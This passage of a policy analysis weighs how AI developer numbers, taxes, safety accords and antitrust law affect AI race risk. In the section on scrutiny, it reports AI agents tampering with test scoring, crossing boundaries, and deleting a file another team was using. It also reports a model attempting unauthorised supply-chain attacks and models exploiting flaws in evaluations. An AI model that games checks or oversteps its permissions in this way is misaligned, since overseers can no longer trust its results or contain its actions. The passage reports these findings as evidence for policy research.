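In this model, which developer a tax removes may matter more than how many it removes. All the developers end up with the same restrictions, and the one that values winning most determines how loose they are. Driving out a more careful developer would leave the developer that values winning most in place. A tax on computing wouldn't single out the most reckless developer, which might be the most willing to pay it.

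### Does the gap between rivals matter more than their number?

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. If e is 1, the risk of disaster is 90 percent when a team leads its only rival by 0.1, but 20 percent when it leads the best of four rivals by 0.8. Two close rivals can therefore be far more dangerous than a leader with several distant followers.

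The number of teams still matters, but only because the best two are usually closer in capability when there are more teams. If capabilities are drawn at random, uniformly between 0 and 1, the average lead is one-third with two teams and one-sixth with five. Removing the second team can make the leader much safer, but removing a team further back has no effect.

A lead matters less in Gan's model, because the prize depends only partly on arriving first. Being a year ahead of two equal rivals raises a developer's chance of winning from 33 to 55 percent. By Gan's formula, this lead lowers the competitive gain from arriving another month earlier from 2.5 to 2.1 percent of the developer's expected payoff. If one of two equal rivals left instead, the gain would fall slightly less, to 2.25 percent.

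Jensen and colleagues also find that a close race can be dangerous. If better models are much harder to make safe, cheaper computing for the weaker developer leads both developers to neglect safety, because it narrows the gap between them. A very large subsidy to one developer has the opposite effect, since its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to spend heavily on safety. A small subsidy may only help it race faster. A tax that exempted an incumbent's own chips would work like a subsidy, so it could make the incumbent safer if its lead became overwhelming and more reckless if it didn't.

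A long lead might even let a developer stop for a while. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes races in which a leader may pause until its rival catches up. But a large gap is less reassuring if followers can also cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can, whereas Gan and Polborn assume that any developer can, which makes a desperate follower dangerous however far behind it is.

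### Do people take more risks when they fall behind?

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this with people recruited online. Their main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward 1 step, while Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one.

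The company in front at the end won a £2 prize, but a setback could wipe out all its earnings from the race. A setback was more likely if the company had chosen Unsafe more often. The researchers varied the maximum chance of a setback, which applied to a winner that had chosen Unsafe in every round.

| Maximum chance of a setback | Participants | Unsafe choices from round two on |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 97 | 64.0 percent |
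| 60 percent | 105 | 55.8 percent |
| 90 percent | 136 | 56.4 percent |

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found no difference. They also found no sign that people who liked gambling chose Unsafe more often. People did take more risks, by about a third of a standard deviation, when the maximum was only 10 percent, but the researchers added that group later.

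The findings about rivals come from unplanned analyses. The clearest is that players copied each other. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. A player who otherwise had a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe would have a 65 percent chance after the rival chose it.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out players' first-round choices. The association also disappeared among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. In a simpler analysis that didn't separate these cases, players who were behind were no more likely to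 take risks.

Every race in the experiment had two players, so it can't compare the gap with the number of rivals. A setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of race with language models and up to five players. Unsafe choices didn't rise or fall steadily as the group grew, and the pattern differed between models. Some models recalled the rules correctly but lost track of the race, so their choices are poor evidence of how companies would behave.

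If recklessness depends on how close developers are to one another, a training levy may do little to reduce it. The newcomers it is most likely to stop would have small budgets and probably trail the leaders by months. The leaders would still be close to one another and have the same reason to hurry. A levy would do more if it stopped a newcomer that was about to catch up.

### Foreign rivals, staff and the public

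None of these models distinguishes developers that a government can tax from those it can't. Suppose three American and two Chinese developers are racing, and a US tax drives out one of the Americans. Going from five developers to four makes no difference in Gan's table. But because only the Americans would pay the tax, it could also narrow the gap between the two groups or put the Chinese developers ahead.

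The models also treat each developer as a single decision-maker. A real company has researchers who may refuse to work on a dangerous AI system, and others who badly want to be first. If a tax closed a careful company, its staff might make their next employer more careful, or help it go faster. The models leave out inspectors and journalists who could expose a reckless developer, and customers who would pay more for a safer product.

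The developers in these models count only their own losses. Even under the common rule in Gan's example, they accept a 6 percent chance of catastrophe, because the rule maximises their combined payoff without including the harm to everyone else. A monopoly would accept the same risk, so reducing the number of developers can't replace a corrective tax. But Gan's example also leaves out what customers gain from better AI, so it can't show what speed would be best for society.

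## Can a few companies agree on safety more easily than many?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote both men and ask what prevents a joint pause. An agreement could matter a great deal, because in Gan's model a developer that slows down alone lowers the risk by only about a quarter as much as a common rule would.

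### Why small groups keep promises more easily

Economists usually study this question with repeated games, in which the same firms meet repeatedly and can punish cheating later. In the standard example, N identical firms agree on a high price that earns them Π in total each period. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of $1 of profit due next period.

1. A firm that keeps the agreement earns Π/N in every period, which is worth Π/(N(1 − δ)) in total.
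2. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes every customer and earns almost Π, but only for one period. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody makes a profit again.
3. Keeping the agreement pays if Π/(N(1 − δ)) is at least Π, or

δ ≥ 1 − 1/N.

Two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.50 to sustain an agreement, three need 0.67 and five need 0.80. The threshold rises because, with more firms, each has a smaller share to lose by breaking the agreement and more customers to win from the others.

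A period here is the time rivals take to notice a breach and respond. At an interest rate of 10 percent, two firms can keep an agreement if rivals respond to cheating within about seven years, while five firms need a response within 2.3 years. If rivals respond within a month, up to 126 firms can keep an agreement. The number of firms therefore matters mainly when cheating is hard to see. The condition shows only that an agreement can last. The firms still have to reach one, and never cooperating is always another equilibrium.

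### Why a race is harder to restrain than a price

The argument depends on the threat of punishment. In a race, a breach may put a developer so far ahead that nobody can punish it. Suppose a firm that breaks the agreement has a probability w of keeping the whole market for good. The condition becomes

δ(1 − w) ≥ 1 − 1/N.

| Firms | Discount factor needed | Longest delay in noticing, at 10 percent interest | Discount factor needed if w is 20 percent |
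|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.50 | 7.3 years | 0.63 |
| Three | 0.67 | 4.3 years | 0.83 |
| Four | 0.75 | 3.0 years | 0.94 |
| Five | 0.80 | 2.3 years | No value is high enough |

With five firms, the agreement gives each firm a fifth of the market, while a breach gives a one-in-five chance of the whole market plus one very profitable period, so breaching is better however patient the firm is. With two firms, the agreement can survive a higher chance of a decisive win, as long as it is below 50 percent. That chance might be large if Korinek and Vipra are right that a leading laboratory could use its own models to extend its lead.

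A breach could also end the game by causing a disaster. No one would be left to punish the cheater, but the cheater would lose everything too. Fear of that loss can replace the threat of punishment, and both of Fudenberg and Koh's models depend on it.

### When two rivals stop together

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop permanently. Advancing raises a firm's profit and lowers its rival's. It also risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and this risk lasts until both have stopped.

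Fudenberg and Koh show that if each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither advances past the point where the hazard (the rate at which disaster strikes) equals the percentage gain in profit from advancing alone. At that point, a firm whose rival has stopped would want to stop too, so either firm can stop knowing that the other will follow.

The argument also works with more than two firms, so a large group can stop if every firm can see all the others. But the hazard at which they stop may be higher. In one example, a firm gains from advancing because its product improves, at a rate of 0.3 a year, and because it takes a larger share of the market. A monopoly has no share to take and would stop when the hazard reached 0.3 a year. Two equal firms could go on until it reached 0.8, and extending the formula to five firms gives 1.1, so most of the increase comes from adding the first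 rival. If the hazard starts at 0.2 and rises by about half each year, it reaches these three levels after 1.0, 3.5 and 4.3 years.

### How delay and distrust keep a race going

Now suppose that each firm learns only after a delay that the other has stopped. The firm that stops loses ground while its rival keeps racing, and the disaster could still happen in the meantime. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, although both firms would be better off if both stopped.

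In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, a year of progress raises a firm's own profit by 65 percent and lowers its rival's by 22 percent. The interest rate is 10 percent, and a race leads to disaster after one year on average. The firms can keep racing indefinitely if news takes more than 15 years to arrive on average. This threshold is high because racing leads to disaster so quickly. With faster news, both firms eventually stop, but each prefers the other to stop first, so they overshoot the ceiling.

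Distrust harms cooperation more than delay does. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops. A firm can then cooperate either by stopping first and hoping its rival follows, or by stopping at the same time as its rival on an agreed date.

When firms learn sooner that a rival has stopped, stopping first becomes more attractive, because a willing rival will follow sooner. But faster news also undermines an agreement to stop on a set date. Each firm is tempted to keep going until it sees the other stop, since it loses little by waiting when news is quick, and if both wait, neither stops.

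The table uses the same example and assumes that each firm sees only about an 8 percent chance that its rival would ever stop.

| Average delay in learning of a stop | What can happen |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 years | Willing firms may stop on an agreed date, or both may race forever |
| Between 7 months and 2.3 years | Both always race until disaster |
| Less than 7 months | Stopping first can pay, so willing firms may stop |

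Inspections that cut the delay from three years to one would therefore destroy the chance of an agreement, but cutting it to a few months could restore that chance. Even with no delay, the model shows only that two willing firms would race forever at most 30 percent of the time. If each firm thought its rival had an even chance of stopping, that limit would fall to about 0.2 percent.

The results also depend on the danger ending when development stops. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where a powerful model remains dangerous for as long as it exists. A firm then compares its gain from advancing with the growth of the hazard rather than the hazard's current level. Firms that already face severe danger have little left to lose, so they race for longer.

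### Could developers slow down instead of stopping?

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace, and danger arises only when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it. Both firms can avoid all risk by advancing at the same pace as safety knowledge, which Fudenberg and Koh call "pacing".

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose safety advances at half the firms' full speed. A year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profit by 65 percent and lowers its rival's by a third. In continuous growth rates, the firm gains 0.5 and its rival loses 0.4, so two firms that race each gain 0.1 a year. Pacing would halve that gain, so each firm would give up 0.05 a year. If the hazard from racing is below 0.05 a year, pacing can't last. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up 0.25 a year,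 half of its own growth. If the hazard is above 0.25, slowing down is worthwhile even when the rival races, so racing at every stage is no longer an equilibrium. Between 0.05 and 0.25, the firms may either pace or race, depending on what each expects the other to do.

Laboratories can support pacing by threatening to race forever if anyone speeds up. This threat is weaker if they keep their newest models hidden, because a cheater can build a lead before its rival finds out. With an interest rate of 15 percent, the paper's formula gives the longest time a model can stay hidden before pacing breaks down.

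| Hazard from racing, per year | Longest time a model can stay hidden |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Pacing fails at any delay |
| 0.06 | 6 months |
| 0.10 | 2.4 years |
| 0.15 | 5 years |
| 0.25 or more | Any length of time |

Developers could still race in every row of the table. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside laboratories, such as those from the research group METR, could shorten the delay by revealing progress before a model is released. Developers that consider the danger moderate need a shorter delay most.

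A tax could also make pacing easier without removing a developer. A tax that takes the same percentage of profit at every level of capability changes nothing in this model, because it shrinks the rewards of racing and pacing by the same proportion. A charge that rises with capability does help: if it lowered a firm's gain from its own progress from 0.5 to 0.45, pacing would become possible at a hazard of 0.025 instead of 0.05.

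Both papers model only two firms, so they can't measure how much harder it is for five firms to agree. They do show that two firms may fail to agree even when both would gain from agreeing.

### What six companies promised at the White House

Support for slowing down grew during 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories asked the US government to create international tools for slowing development if AI began to advance beyond human control, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). In September, Amodei called for pacing frontier AI development, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support.

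On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. President Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text, which asks each company for "four layers of controls and audits":

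1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
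4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people.

According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, and the accord states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promise and no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI.

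Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei stressed that it is only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), and Zuckerberg used the same words (The Hitavada, 2026, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*). Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the voluntary approach in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered (Londono, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

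The accord is a weak test of whether rivals can restrain one another. A company can carry out all four layers and still train as fast as it likes, so keeping the promise puts it at little disadvantage in the race. The auditors report to the company's own board, so rivals may never learn of a failure, and the accord gives them no way to respond if they do. The promise about hacking also suits the companies' own interests, since Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed models reaching systems outside their tests. The regular meetings could lead to something stronger, but an agreement on how fast to train would raise a legal problem.

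### Is it legal to agree to slow down?

US antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies can usually share a method for detecting dangerous behaviour, but a joint promise to delay better products looks much more like a cartel, because it restricts what customers can buy and relieves each company of pressure from the others.

Good motives may not protect companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful. In a 1940 case about oil companies, it had also ruled that informal approval from government officials gives no immunity, so a president's signature on an accord would be a poor defence.

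Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Similar public statements by several chief executives don't prove an agreement, but even a weak lawsuit can make company lawyers cautious about meetings.

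Even without a waiver, the Justice Department can tell companies by letter whether it intends to challenge a plan they describe to it. Such a letter could protect talks about testing or security, but it doesn't stop private lawsuits. A law limiting how fast all companies could develop AI would avoid this problem, because each company would be obeying the law instead of a private agreement.

### Nuclear operators that policed one another

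The US nuclear industry shows that companies can hold one another to a higher standard. In December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, the utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff on loan from other utilities, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO doesn't publish the grades but shares them with the utilities' chief executives, so a chief executive whose plant is badly run has to face peers who know its grade.

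The title of Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes why it worked. Another accident anywhere could have turned the public and regulators against every plant. Federal law also makes the owner of every US reactor contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, at present up to roughly $160 million per reactor. The industry's insurer considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums.

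Peer pressure had limits, however, and at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania it worked only after the government used its power to close the plant. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sharply criticised the management to the company's board, and the top executives left.

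INPO is also poor evidence that a few companies can agree on safety more easily than many, because it had dozens of members. These utilities mostly sold electricity at regulated prices in separate territories, so they could help each other run reactors safely without losing customers. Ownership and competition in the industry changed later.

### Carmakers accused of agreeing to do less

In January 1969, the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that they had conspired since 1953 to hold back devices that reduce smog. The companies had agreed to share patents on these devices, but according to the government, they had also agreed that none would install a device before the others did.

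The carmakers had told California they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved four devices made by outside suppliers, and that approval triggered a state law requiring controls on 1966 models. The carmakers then found they could meet the earlier date with devices of their own. In 1969 they settled the case without admitting guilt, through a consent decree, which is a court order that both sides accept. The decree barred them from restraining competition over pollution controls and from exchanging confidential research on them.

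In 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had similarly agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, though they had the technology to do so. Diesel cars can remove harmful nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. At technical meetings from 2009 to 2014, the companies agreed on the sizes of AdBlue tanks and how far a car should go between refills. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing, because it had revealed the cartel.

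These groups had four and three members. Their small size may have made agreement easier, but what they agreed on was to do less.

### What decides which way a small group goes?

Nuclear operators had a strong reason to worry about the least safe among them, because each would pay for another's accident. The carmakers had no such reason, since smog harmed the people who breathed it and nobody could trace an illness to one company's cars. AI developers are in between, because a disaster at one could bring harsh rules for all of them, but they have no common pool that pays for the damage. A law could create one by making every frontier developer contribute when another causes a catastrophe. But if each owed the same amount, the pool would burden newcomers as a flat fee does.

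Outsiders also mattered in each case. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant that ignored INPO. In California, suppliers with no stake in the carmakers' agreement showed that cleaner exhaust was possible. In Europe, the threat of a fine led a member to confess. The White House accord requires outside auditors, but the companies choose them and no agency backs the auditors.

Whether companies agree may depend most on how safety affects profit. A safe reactor spends less time shut down, and regulated utilities could usually pass the cost of improvements on to customers. Cleaner exhaust made cars more expensive to build, and few buyers would pay more for it, so the carmakers saved money by holding back together. AI safety includes both kinds of work. Companies should find it fairly easy to agree on better security, which protects a valuable model from thieves, and on agents that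 don't break into other systems, which customers want. But slowing development or delaying a release for testing reduces sales.

Because of that difference, the wording of an antitrust waiver matters. A waiver covering all talks about safety would protect companies that agreed to test more, but it could also protect companies that agreed that none of them would test more than the others, which is close to what the European carmakers did with their tanks. A narrower waiver could cover only minimum standards, let each company exceed them, and require the companies to publish their agreements.

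## Do fewer developers face less scrutiny?

The carmakers could no longer excuse delaying exhaust controls once other companies had working devices. AI developers also make claims about what is safe and feasible, and outsiders can check those claims more easily when several companies do the same work. If a tax reduced the number of developers, some of that checking could disappear.

### How rivals make a company accountable

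The simplest check is to run the same test on every company's product. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published results for AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant run five times. Cheating included tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary to reach a goal. One agent, told to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

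Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheating in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. Someone with only Google's figure couldn't tell whether any developer could do better. Most public safety data still comes from developers' tests of their own models, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

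Customers can respond to such results by switching developers. Business customers do switch, as Anthropic's gains on OpenAI suggest, but there is no good evidence that safety was the reason.

Employees know about dangers that outside tests miss, and they can object more freely if another company would hire them. Korinek and Vipra note, for example, that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they disagreed with its increasingly market-oriented direction. But having a rival to join helps little if an employee thinks it is just as reckless. According to the Center for AI Safety, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he warned that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

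Outside researchers can use one company's practice to show what others could do. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI tested the safeguards that four developers use to stop their models from helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards held, while xAI's and Google's could each be broken for under $300. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard that includes only defences developers already use, so a company that fell short could hardly call it unworkable.

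Governments can scrutinise an AI developer in some ways even if it has no competitors. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release and compared it with two earlier OpenAI models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the new model attempted unauthorised attacks more often than either earlier model. A government could make the same comparison if OpenAI were the only developer. It would learn that the problem was getting worse, but it couldn't look at another company's models to see whether the problem had been solved there.

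Each extra developer probably adds less than the one before. Suppose each has a 30 percent chance of adopting a costly safeguard, regardless of what the others do. The chance that at least one adopts it, and so shows that it works, is 51 percent with two developers, 66 percent with three, 76 percent with four and 83 percent with five.

Which developer a tax keeps out may matter more. In Gray Swan's cheating test, OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven best models, and open models from followers such as Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. If a tax kept out a follower like these, the industry would lose little good practice to learn from. But Anthropic was a newcomer in 2021, and the industry would lose much more if a tax kept out the next company like it.

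### Does competition make companies spend more on safety?

Some evidence from other industries suggests that firms with fewer competitors face less scrutiny. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) describes research in which firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety, have lower injury rates, and tie executives' pay to environmental and social goals.

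Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells access to its AI to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. If the AI gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost through fines or a damaged reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can collect data to train the AI to be safer. An agency's cost per unit is

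c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β,

where k is the agency's own safety data and n is the provider's. The cost with perfect training is a, while b sets how much accidents add and β how quickly training reduces them. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general data helps less than data from the agency's own work.

An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. Each agency therefore does more safety training than would maximise the combined profit of the agencies and the provider. The table applies Tsoy's formulas with β = 1 and moderately similar services, and sets the training behind each agency's AI at 100 when there are two agencies.

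| Agencies | Safety training under competition | Training that would maximise combined profit |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 100 | 87 |
| Four | 87 | 62 |
| Eight | 72 | 39 |

Competition leads to more training than a cartel would choose. But training still falls as agencies are added, because each agency sells less and so gains less from lowering its costs.

The provider spends more on safety when it has more client firms, because the same training lets it charge all of them higher fees. If ρ is 0.5 and agencies pay by subscription, doubling their number leads the provider to collect four times as much safety data. The agencies' AI doesn't become safer at first, because they cut their own training by the same amount. Total training rises only once the provider does so much that the agencies stop training altogether. The provider may also do too little, since it keeps only part of the gain. In the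 same example, with equal bargaining power, it collects a quarter of the data that would maximise combined profit.

This effect comes from the number of client firms. If the same number of firms compete more fiercely, a provider that charges by the token spends less on safety. Tsoy also suggests that the number of competing providers shouldn't matter, because rivals push down the provider's fees without changing the return on safety training. On that view, a tax that left fewer developers wouldn't reduce safety spending, but one that left fewer businesses using AI might.

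But the agencies in the model already know how safe the AI is, so they learn nothing from comparing providers. Tsoy also assumes that safety training never makes the AI less useful, and leaves out catastrophic risks. Polborn's race model instead assumes that looser restrictions make an AI more competitive. Much of the disagreement about competition is therefore about whether safety helps a company sell its product.

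### When customers want a lenient inspector

Competition can also reward companies for breaking rules. In New York, private garages test cars' emissions at a price the state sets. Owners want their cars to pass, and they were 11 percent less likely to return the next year to a garage that had failed them, so a garage that failed a car could lose years of repair work.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. They counted each facility's rivals within 0.2 miles and adjusted for the cars' model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so with each additional rival, about one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead.

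Three further results suggest that garages were cheating:

- Nearby rivals made no difference to facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles.
- The effect appeared in cars from model years 1996 to 2000, whose tests were easier to manipulate, but hardly at all in newer ones.
- Each rival raised the pass rate about four times as much at facilities in their first year as at established ones. New facilities with no rival nearby were stricter than average.

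Credit rating agencies face similar pressure, because the companies that issue bonds pay for the ratings. Moody's and S&P had long dominated the business when a third agency, Fitch, grew large enough to compete with them. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studies how Fitch's growth affected the other two. Moody's and S&P's ratings rose, matched bond yields less closely and became worse at predicting defaults. The worse predictions are the most telling finding, since higher ratings alone could have meant safer bonds.

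The interpretation is open to dispute, because Fitch may have grown fastest in industries whose ratings were rising for other reasons. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined the effect of Fitch's market share.

In both cases the competing firms were the inspectors. The closest parallel in AI is an auditor that a developer chooses and pays, and the studies support Charlie Bullock's prediction that such auditors would compete to be lenient. A government could avoid this by assigning auditors itself, regardless of the number of developers. Competition among developers would lower safety in the same way only where customers wanted a less safe product, such as an agent that ignores websites' rules to finish a job faster.

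### Harms that customers never see

A company that uses AI agents every day will soon notice if they cheat. In 125 runs, a model with a 0.8 percent cheating rate cheats about once, and one with an 8 percent rate cheats about ten times.

Customers can't learn from a developer's track record how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Suppose one developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 1 in 100 chance. The first has a 99 percent chance of getting through ten years without one, and the second has a 90 percent chance. If neither caused a catastrophe in ten years, customers would still have almost no evidence about which was safer. Even customers who knew might buy the riskier product if it was better, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

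| Check | Faults that customers notice | Rare catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing test results | Works well | Works only if tests pick up warning signs |
| Customers leaving | Works if switching is easy | Works poorly |
| Staff objecting or resigning | Helps, but customers often notice anyway | Can give the earliest warning |
| Rivals exposing faults | Works well, since they gain customers | Works poorly for dangers that rivals share |
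| Government inspection | Helps | Matters most, since a government can stop a company |

Everyday faults may be warning signs of worse ones. The title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, states this view. InternetUA mentions a supporting August study by Anthropic, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. If that holds generally, Gray Swan's comparison is also useful evidence about catastrophic risk.

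Cheating by models also makes tests less reliable. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, and warns that a model that exploits a flaw in a test can seem to have completed a difficult task. An inspector then has to examine how the model got its answer, which takes time and skilled staff.

### Few companies to inspect, and none to spare

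A government can inspect a few companies more thoroughly than many. An agency with 60 specialists could assign 20 to each of three developers, but only five to each of twelve. This advantage of concentration matters because governments struggle to hire AI experts. However, a few companies can also organise more easily to lobby the agency.

Having fewer firms makes it harder to punish one when an inspector finds something wrong. New York's 11,000 testing facilities were hard to monitor, but the state could punish some of them without leaving drivers nowhere to get their cars tested. In 2010 it revoked 66 inspection licences and suspended 109. A government that depends on one AI developer for its hospitals, banks and armed forces can't suspend that developer without disrupting them.

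Suppose four developers each supply $10 billion worth of AI services a month, and one commits a serious breach. If its rivals can take over 70 percent of its work, suspending it for a month costs $3 billion. If a single developer supplies all $40 billion, suspending it for a month costs the whole amount. A government that expects $10 billion of harm from letting the developer continue would suspend it in the first case but not in the second, so a sole developer that knows this has less reason to obey the rules.

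Auditing suggests that authorities may treat a company more leniently when it has few competitors. In 2002 a criminal conviction put Arthur Andersen out of business. It had been one of the five accounting firms that audited most large American companies. When KPMG, another of the five, admitted in 2005 to selling fraudulent tax shelters, prosecutors agreed to defer the case in return for $456 million and better conduct. A trial might have left only three large firms. Boeing's regulator faces a similar problem because the company is so important to the United States.

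A government could require hospitals and banks to keep a second AI supplier ready, which would make suspending the first one less disruptive. That works only if a second supplier exists and has enough computing power to take on the extra work.

### When everyone relies on the same model

Relying on one supplier also means everyone can fail at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, stopping flights and hospital appointments on the same day.

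Whether more models would be safer depends on the kind of failure. Suppose each model independently has a 1 percent chance of developing a serious fault in a given year. If hospitals are spread across four models, the chance that all four fail in the same year is one in 100 million, compared with 1 percent if every hospital uses the same model. But if any faulty model could cause a catastrophe by itself, the yearly risk is 3.9 percent with four models and 1 percent with one.

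Different developers' models probably have related faults, because developers use similar methods and train on similar data. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five of the OpenAI and Anthropic models tested broke the rules of cybersecurity exercises. Neither company's tested models avoided this fault, so counting developers overstates the protection that variety gives.

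### Should there be a single national project?

The extreme form of concentration is a national project in which a government merges its country's leading developers or takes over their most advanced work. Supporters say this would end the domestic race. In Gan's model, a monopoly lowers the risk of catastrophe as much as a common speed rule does. A single project would also have fewer sites to protect from spies, and its members could pool their safety research without breaking antitrust law.

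Opponents of having fewer developers worry most about who would control advanced AI. Korinek and Vipra argue that if AI matches people at all mental work, market concentration would probably give whoever controls it unprecedented power, in politics as well as the economy. They see competition policy as a check on that power. A government that owned the only advanced AI could use it for surveillance or to stay in power, and no rival company could offer its opponents an equally capable system.

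A national project would also lose most of the checks that rivals provide. Staff who objected would have no other domestic frontier developer to join, and secrecy could keep out testers such as Gray Swan. The government would inspect its own work. The Manhattan Project was so secret that Harry Truman learned its details only after he became president. A legislature could appoint independent inspectors with security clearances, but they would have no domestic rival to compare the project with.

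A project could also prompt another country to speed up its own work, which would replace a race between companies with a race between governments. The project could still help if two governments could reach an agreement more easily than a dozen companies.

A common limit on the speed of AI development could slow several companies without merging them, so they could still be compared with one another. The government would have to detect and stop violations at each company, whereas it could order a single project to slow down directly.

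## What do airlines and nuclear power show about profits, competition and safety?

A tax that drove out some AI developers could leave the others richer and less worried about rivals. A richer company can afford more safety work but may not choose to do it. Economists have studied the link between money and safety in airlines and nuclear power. Their results are easy to misread because profitability and concentration are different. An airline can lose money with only one competitor or earn a good profit with ten.

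### Do airlines have more accidents when they earn less?

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Rose measured profitability by operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating expenses but before interest and tax. The study compared each airline's accidents with its margin in the previous year, because an accident could itself reduce profit in the year it happened.

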